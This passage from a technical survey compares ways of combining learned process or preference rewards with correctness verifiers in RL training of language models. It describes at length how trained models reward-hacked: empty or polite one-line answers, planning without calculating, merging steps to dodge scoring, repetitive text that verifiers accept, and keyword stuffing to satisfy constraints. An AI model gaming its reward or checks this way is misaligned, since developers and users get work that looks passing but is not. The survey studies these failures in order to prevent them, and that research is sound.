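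Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step alone. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that step's score, and later steps receive zero, so the steps in the example receive −0.5, −0.5 and 0. Training also subtracts a baseline under both rules. PURE approximates this scoring by weighting the step scores so that the lowest one dominates.

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of each used process scores alone, another used verdicts alone, and a third used process scores on every problem plus verdicts on a random tenth. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests.

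| Model | Before training | Process scores | Verdicts | Process scores, verdicts on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The largest gain is the least reliable because it comes from AMC 2023, a test of only 40 problems. The version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on both process scores and verdicts scored 82.5% on it, while the versions trained on only one of the two each scored 60%. That difference of nine problems accounts for most of the combined version's overall lead. On the other four tests, the combined version averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.4% for process scores alone and 45.3% for verdicts alone.

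The other two models give better support, because their leads of 2.0 and 2.7 points don't depend on AMC. There is some doubt about Qwen2.5-7B, though, because a separate table lists a combined run with exactly the same five results that the main table gives for process scores alone. One of the two is probably mislabelled.

All of these scores come from the best saved checkpoint, which overstates how well the runs without verdicts went. In PURE's run on process scores alone, the logged verdicts fell sharply at step 270 while the process reward kept rising, which showed reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues saw such hacking in every experiment that used only process scores. They report that the run combining process scores with verdicts trained about as stably as the one on verdicts alone.

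Checks on 800 problems probably protect the other 7,200 because the model has no information about which problems are checked. A habit such as giving an empty answer spreads to all of them, and it lowers the reward on the checked ones. This works only while some rollouts still solve the problem, because when every response in a group is empty, they all get the same verdict. The checks therefore have to penalize the habit early.

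The share that suffices may depend on the process reward model, because some are easier to exploit than others. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found that models quickly exploited a process reward model trained on labelled steps. Their alternative learns from a language model's judgements of where a solution first goes wrong, without labels or reference answers. Models exploited it less often and less severely, but still did in some runs.

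When Cheng and colleagues used the usual credit rule, which sums the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25 with or without correctness verdicts. By training step 80, the average score had dropped to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. In this setting, the method of assigning credit to individual steps mattered more than whether a tenth of the problems had a correctness term.

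#### What the models learned to do

The hacking took three forms. When step scores were summed, the model learned to plan without solving anything, because planning steps earned high scores and calculations risked low ones. Asked to evaluate an expression with three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps, each under its own heading, about which identities to use and never calculated a number.

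A poorly chosen baseline led the model to put its whole solution into one step. The baseline penalised responses with many steps, and the software split responses into steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines. In one such response, it misplaced a triangle on a coordinate grid and found a length of √545 (about 23) instead of 30. The process reward model could no longer score the faulty step separately.

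The most common exploit under process scores alone was to write almost nothing, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for the first step can't depend on whether a solution follows. A polite phrase contains no error, so it receives a high score. Cheng and colleagues consider this outcome inevitable when current process reward models are used alone, and they added verdicts partly to prevent it.

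#### A collapse in five updates

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and left the verdicts unchanged, which halved λ on the checked problems. Qwen2.5-7B trained normally for 360 steps. At step 361, it began producing long, highly repetitive responses that the verifier marked correct, and by step 365 both accuracy and reward had collapsed.

The verifier checked only the final answer, so the repetitive responses earned the full correctness reward, and a larger λ would have reinforced them too. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these responses a reward of 0, using a score that measures repeated text to identify them. This helped little, because the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which the score did not detect.

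Cheng and colleagues saved checkpoints every 50 steps, but the collapse took five, so monitoring would have to be faster to help. An automatic stop triggered by a jump in response length or in the share of truncated responses would have had a better chance of catching it than a periodic accuracy test.

### Retraining the reward model instead of raising the weight

A larger λ may outweigh the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses correctness checks to keep correcting the reward model. Its reward model takes the reference answer as input along with the response, so it is closer to a learned verifier than to a model of human preferences.

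In each training step, GRPO first updates the language model using the reward model's scores. Then, for each problem, the method picks a rollout that a rule-based checker has accepted, and a second language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. After the checker confirms that the new answer fails, the method trains the reward model to score the original above the rewritten version. The checker's verdicts affect the reward only through this retraining, so there is no λ to set.

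Hong and colleagues chose this design because most of their checker's mistakes are rejections of correct answers. On a benchmark of maths answers, 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct responses. The responses it accepts are therefore good training examples, but many of those it rejects would teach the reward model to mark down correct work.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
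|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based verdict | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Retrained reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The figures are averages over five maths tests. For Qwen with the fixed reward model, Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9%, but the five scores they list average 29.2%. The training reward in the fixed-model run climbed to nearly 1 around step 120 as accuracy fell. When the reward model was retrained, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

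Retraining prevented the collapse, but it scored only about half a point higher than the plain verdict on each model. That difference is too small to show that retraining beats a simple correctness reward where one is available. Hong and colleagues also didn't compare retraining with a weighted sum of the fixed reward model and the verdict, which would test whether retraining works better than raising λ.

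The reward model judged about 89.4% of benchmark responses correctly before training and around 89.7% during retraining. Training collapsed in one case and stayed stable in the other, even though the reward model's accuracy was nearly the same. A reward model's score on a fixed benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand a model that is optimising against it.

If the checker accepts none of the rollouts for a problem, the method has no example from that problem to train the reward model on. A correctness term has the same limitation. The wrong examples are made by rewriting correct solutions, so they may not resemble whatever the language model has learned to exploit. Retraining also takes more computation because the second model has to write a wrong solution for each problem.

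### Does a more conservative starting model help?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that models kept closer to familiar behaviour before training on a learned reward later exploited it more, the opposite of what might be expected. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three KL strengths (β), then continued training against the average score of three small reward models while measuring accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage adds up how far the learned reward exceeded accuracy, each relative to its starting value. It was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

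This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in increasing order one time in six even if β had no effect. The same β also set the penalty strength in the second stage, so the runs differed in more than their starting models.

The damage measure is also a problem because it counts only the moments when the learned reward is ahead. The learned reward was behind for most of training, and the difference reached about −3 million in the run with the lowest β. A ratio that large can arise only if one of the starting values was almost zero, so the measure may reflect how the runs began more than how much they exploited the reward.

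The evidence also doesn't support the explanation Sahoo and colleagues propose, which is that a higher β makes the model's output less varied and therefore more open to exploitation. The measured entropy was nearly the same in all three starting models (0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in their appendix shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of what they set out to prove. The experiment gives developers a reason not to assume that a conservative start is protective, but it doesn't show that such a start does harm.

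### Where the learned reward still decides alone

Even with a perfect verifier, raising λ does not change the relative odds of two correct responses. If the verifier's verdict is the only reward, the ideal optimum keeps the odds they had in the starting model, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes for any responses with equal rewards. Once a preference score is added, it alone changes those odds. If a padded correct response scores 0.3 higher than a concise one and β is 0.1, the odds of the padded response over the concise one increase by a factor of about 20, whatever the value of λ.

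The learned reward can also be exploited when every response in a group gets the same correctness verdict, because identical verdicts cancel out. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that the process reward model alone drives G3PO's updates in such groups. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves, so the learned reward can gain influence late in training, when the model has had the most time to learn to exploit that reward's errors.

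This fits the extended runs, where responses grew much longer while accuracy hardly fell. A model can produce ever longer correct solutions without losing accuracy, at least until they reach the length limit. Pronesti and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens. Responses averaged 981 tokens under the plain sum, so some solutions may have been cut short, which could account for part of the 1.6-point fall in accuracy.

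The methods described earlier differ in how much of this opening they leave:

| Method | All responses wrong | All responses correct | Correct responses in a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, HERO, G3PO | Learned reward decides | Learned reward decides | Learned reward decides |
| VeriGate | Learned reward decides | No update | All treated alike |
| PROF | No update | No update | Learned reward selects which to keep |

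VeriGate doesn't use the learned reward on problems the model has mastered, but it does use it on groups where every response is wrong. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model is easiest to exploit on those groups.

Developers who want preference scores to improve correct answers can't fully prevent the model from exploiting the learned reward, because the same comparisons that teach it to write clearly can also teach it to pad. Raising λ doesn't limit this exploitation, but developers can do so by keeping a KL penalty, shrinking the update when preference scores barely differ, or ending training once length and learned reward rise without any gain in accuracy.

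## What happens when the correctness check is wrong or gamed

A large λ protects training from a faulty reward model, but it also ties the language model more closely to the verifier. Increasing λ reinforces the verifier's mistakes and any useless responses that can pass the check.

### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier's recall is the share of correct responses that it accepts, so a verifier with low recall rejects many correct responses (false negatives). Its precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, so when precision is low, many of the responses it accepts are wrong (false positives).

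Tao and colleagues measured both on 750 responses to hard-to-check maths problems. Their figures imply that about 386 were correct and 364 were wrong. The approximate counts in the last two columns are based on these totals.

| Verifier | Recall | Precision | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based checker | 10.1% | 97.5% | 347 | 1 |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 237 | 6 |
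| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 100% | 122 | 0 |
| Language model trained to verify | 49.5% | 89.3% | 195 | 23 |
| Reward model, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 32 | 169 |
| Reward model, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 145 | 66 |

The rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but even the best of them rejects nearly a third of the correct ones. At a low threshold, the reward model accepts most of those rejected correct answers, but it also accepts almost half of the wrong ones. At a higher threshold of 7, it still accepts more wrong answers than the best checker and also rejects more correct ones.

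These problems were chosen because they are hard to check, but ordinary training sets show a milder version of the same pattern. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based verifiers had a precision above 99% on four maths datasets but an average recall of 86%. Recall was lower for responses from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. A verifier that works well enough at the start of training may therefore work less well as the model improves.

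### What each kind of error teaches

A false negative discourages a correct response. The model may learn to write answers in a form the verifier accepts, which does little harm. But if the verifier can't match any form of the correct answer to the reference, it rejects every attempt, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the correctness check.

A false positive rewards a wrong response, and the model can learn to repeat it even if false positives are rare at first. If the verifier accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5, so training strongly reinforces whatever fooled the verifier.

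If errors were random, their average effect would be easy to calculate. With r for recall and f for the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts,

average verdict = f + (r − f) · c

where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The term f is the same for every response, so a weight of λ on the faulty verdict acts on average like a weight of λ(r − f) on true correctness. That is 0.68λ for the best rule-based checker in the table, 0.45λ for the reward model at its low threshold and 0.10λ for the simple checker. A developer could compensate by raising λ, although the verdicts would still be noisier.

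Verifier errors are rarely random. A verifier that can't parse one way of writing an interval will fail on it every time, and a trick that gets a wrong answer past it once will usually work again. Raising λ therefore strengthens the training signal from these errors as well as from correct checks.

### One wrongly rejected answer

Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that under strict priority, a verifier's errors affect the advantage at full strength. In the theory section's example of four responses, the two accepted responses have preference scores of 0.3 and 0.5, and the two rejected ones have 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose the response scored 0.9 is correct, but the verifier rejected it because it gives the answer in words. The table shows its advantage with the right verdict and with the wrong one.

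| Method | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 0.93 | −0.13 | 1.06 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 4 | 0.65 | −0.70 | 1.35 |
| G3PO | 2.00 | −0.67 | 2.67 |

At λ = 0.5, training still encourages the response despite the error. It discourages the response slightly at λ = 1 and strongly at λ = 4. With G3PO, training discourages the best response in the group. Part of G3PO's larger loss comes from the larger scale of its advantages. On the same scale as the sums, the loss would be about 1.55. A heavily weighted sum therefore penalizes the response for the check's error almost as much as strict priority does. Adding the two signals gives little protection unless the weight is low.

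A low weight would also give 0.49 to a response that really was wrong and scored 0.9. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how many of the rejected responses with high scores are correct. Tao and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. About 25% of the responses that their best rule-based checker rejected were correct. If the reward model scores those as highly as other correct responses, then about 54% of the rejected responses with a score of 7 or more were correct. On problems like these, a high preference score is real evidence that the verifier made a mistake, but on problems with plain numerical answers, where recall is close to 100%, it is mostly evidence that the reward model did.

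### Training with faulty verifiers

#### Recovering correct answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied false negatives in a large maths dataset. Two language models re-examined about 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected, and agreed that 38.5% were correct. This is a share of the rejected responses, not of all correct responses. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer, followed by formatting and notation.

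Early in GRPO training, the verifier found no correct rollout for about 50% of prompts, while the language models found none for about 35%. So on roughly 15% of prompts, the model had solved the problem but got no learning signal from the verifier. If the training had also used a preference score, that score alone would have ranked the responses to those prompts.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck responses that the rule-based verifier had rejected. Using it during training raised average accuracy on four tests by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, where the gains were 10.0 and 6.4 points, compared with averages of 0.2 and 1.6 on the other three tests. These gains are probably close to the most that such a repair can achieve, because Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which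 the rule-based verifier was known to fail. However, they scored the other three tests with that same verifier, which may have hidden some of the gain.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with rule-based and model-based verifiers. A strong model-based verifier mattered much more when the answers were hard to check.

#### A better verifier that made training worse

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a rule-based verifier. In other runs, they also had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model recheck the responses that the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf model as the second checker, the best average accuracy on six tests was 57.3%, up from 55.0% with the rules alone.

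They then fine-tuned the second verifier for this task. On responses that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But training with this better verifier reached only 55.6% and collapsed after about 450 iterations. The reward surged while the share of correct responses, as judged by GPT-4o on a sample from each checkpoint, kept falling. The model had learned to give near-empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted.

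It is unclear why the model exploited only the fine-tuned verifier. When Huang and colleagues tested both verifiers directly, near-empty answers fooled the original 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%, but meaningless text fooled the original more often (20.8% versus 10.6%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training wasn't strong enough to find the original verifier's weaknesses. A single unlucky run probably doesn't explain the exploitation, because it also appeared when they trained on another set of maths problems and on general science questions. On the other maths set, accuracy dropped from 58.7% to 55.5% with the fine-tuned verifier.

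A verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was more robust. In a run with this kind of verifier, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate throughout.

#### When cheap verifiers are good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using up to twelve language models as verifiers to grade responses against a list of criteria. Three frontier models then graded the trained models. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive verifier, scored on average within about one percentage point of those trained with the best available verifier, and grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models.

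A verifier's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict how well training worked. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score (F₁, which combines precision and recall) of 0.76, and the model trained with it was among the best. Qwen3-8B scored nearly the same, but when it was the verifier for its own training, it ended up worse than without training. Very weak verifiers could also harm the trained models, particularly the smallest.

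#### Why the results differ

These results are all consistent with accuracy on a fixed set of responses being a poor guide to how a verifier will perform in training. Similarly, the benchmark accuracy of Hong and colleagues' reward model barely differed between a run that collapsed and one that didn't.

Differences between tasks explain some of the remaining disagreement over how much errors matter. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a medical question had about 12 criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores on them. If errors on 12 equally weighted criteria are independent, the error in their average is about 3.5 times smaller than the error on each one. A verifier that is equally harsh on every response also does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. A maths answer, however, gets a single verdict, so one error moves the response from the top of the reward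 scale to the bottom.

The type of error probably matters more than the error rate. In the maths experiments, false negatives lowered accuracy by a few points, while false positives that the model learned to produce ended the run. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. This might explain why two verifiers with the same agreement score produced such different models, but Plesner and colleagues did not analyse which errors each verifier made.

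None of these experiments combined the verdict with a learned preference score, so they provide only indirect evidence about λ. Repeating one with a preference score, at several values of λ, would show whether lowering λ compensates for a poor verifier in practice, as it does in the worked example.

### Responses that pass the check but are poor

A verifier can also be right about everything it checks and still reward bad responses, because it doesn't check everything that matters. The clearest examples are instructions such as "mention this word at least five times", which a short program can verify.

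Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used GRPO to train language models to follow verifiable constraints. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the question.

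Training on constraints alone raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, the usual test of constraint following, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, a harder test with unfamiliar constraints. But its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the general quality of responses. Maths accuracy barely changed, so the model had not become worse at everything.

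Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same trade-off in five model configurations. On average, constraint training raised the share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models satisfied from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality, rated from 1 to 10 by a language model, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. They also found signs of the trade-off in released models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints they compared, the version trained with verifiable rewards followed constraints better but answered the request less well than the version before it. That training included other tasks, so constraint rewards may not be the only cause.

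Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraints before training. Some loss of quality could be acceptable because a constraint can make a good answer harder to write, but on these prompts the model had shown that it could satisfy the constraints and still write a good answer.

A stronger KL penalty restored quality but prevented most of the learning. When Yoon and colleagues increased β for Qwen3-1.7B until quality returned to its starting value of 3.98, the share of prompts with satisfied constraints rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 41.4% under the weak penalty.

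### Using preference to restrain the correctness term

In the previous section, correctness verdicts limited the harm from exploiting a learned reward. Here the roles are reversed, and a learned reward can limit the harm from exploiting the verdicts. Pyatkin and colleagues used a threshold rule for this. With V for the total reward from the verifiers and S for a reward model's score, the final reward is

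V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

V if V ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. For a prompt with one constraint worth 1 point, a good response that satisfies it gets 2, a poor one that satisfies it gets 0.5, and any response that breaks it gets 0. In a group of one good response, one poor response and two that break the constraint, the poor response has an advantage of −0.13, so training discourages it slightly. With the verdict alone as the reward, the good and poor responses would both have an advantage of 0.87.

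The rule also limits exploitation of the reward model, because a score of 30 earns no more than a score of 8, and responses that fail the check gain nothing from a high score. However, the rule does not strictly prioritize constraints. A good response that satisfies one of two constraints gets 2, while a poor one that satisfies both gets 1.5.

With this rule, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, recovering about 84% of the loss. It kept less than half of the gain on IFEval (86.1) and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench (30). Pyatkin and colleagues report only one threshold and one bonus size, so a milder version might have preserved more of both gains.

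#### A threshold for each prompt

Reward models learn only from differences between scores for the same prompt, so a score of 7 may mean different things for different prompts. If every acceptable response to a prompt scores above 7, they all get the bonus, and the rule can't distinguish good responses from poor ones.

In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) therefore set the threshold separately for each prompt. They were training a Russian-language model for use inside a company, and a reward based only on verifiers had led to answers with almost no content. When told to write an answer whose lines spelled out a word, the model wrote only that word's letters and ignored the question. Their version of the rule compares each response's reward model score with the average score of eight responses to the same prompt from a much larger model.

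They tried several alternatives on an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of constraints satisfied on a Russian version of IFEval.

| Training | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 76.5% |
| DPO | 75.0% |
| Verifiers with a length penalty | 79.4% |
| Verifiers with a penalty from a language-model judge | 76.4% |
| Reward model, threshold from reference answers | 79.1% |
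| Reward model, threshold from the model's own responses | 79.3% |
| Reward model, threshold from the larger model | 80.2% |

The larger model's threshold did best, but it beat a simple length penalty by only 0.8 points. The table also omits the comparisons that matter most here: a run with a fixed threshold, a run with verifiers alone, and the stronger KL penalty that Tsymboi and colleagues say they tried. It measures constraint following, although the penalties were meant to protect quality.

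Results from the 32-billion-parameter model suggest that constraint training with the final rule did little damage to quality. The model's score rose from 92.5 to 94.9 on a public test of open-ended answers and fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on the company's test of its own requests.

#### When the restraint is itself exploited

Yoon and colleagues tried to protect quality without a reward model. They first gave a bonus to responses to which the starting model assigned high probability, given the request without its constraints. The model learned to produce long, repetitive text, which is highly predictable. Its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than with no bonus.

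Their eventual method, CALIF, sets limits instead. It compares each response with two that the starting model wrote, one with the constraints in the prompt and one without. A response gets a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint and its likelihood falls between theirs. If its likelihood is higher than both, it gets no reward at all. For the same model, quality was 4.01 after training, and the share of prompts with satisfied constraints rose from 22.2% to 28.8%. That increase is about a third of the gain from training on constraints alone.

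Quality held up at every bonus size from 0.001 to 1, which corresponds to a λ from 1,000 down to 1. GRPO's standardization may be the reason, since even a bonus of 0.001 determines the update when every response in a group satisfies the same share of constraints. A second signal may therefore be able to protect quality even when correctness has a very large nominal weight, provided that in many groups all responses get the same correctness verdict.

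None of these rules helps with false negatives. They use the second signal only after the verifier has accepted some part of the response, so a good answer that the verifier wrongly rejects in full still gets no reward. Adding a second verifier for rejected responses addresses this problem, but Huang and colleagues found that it gives the model something new to exploit.
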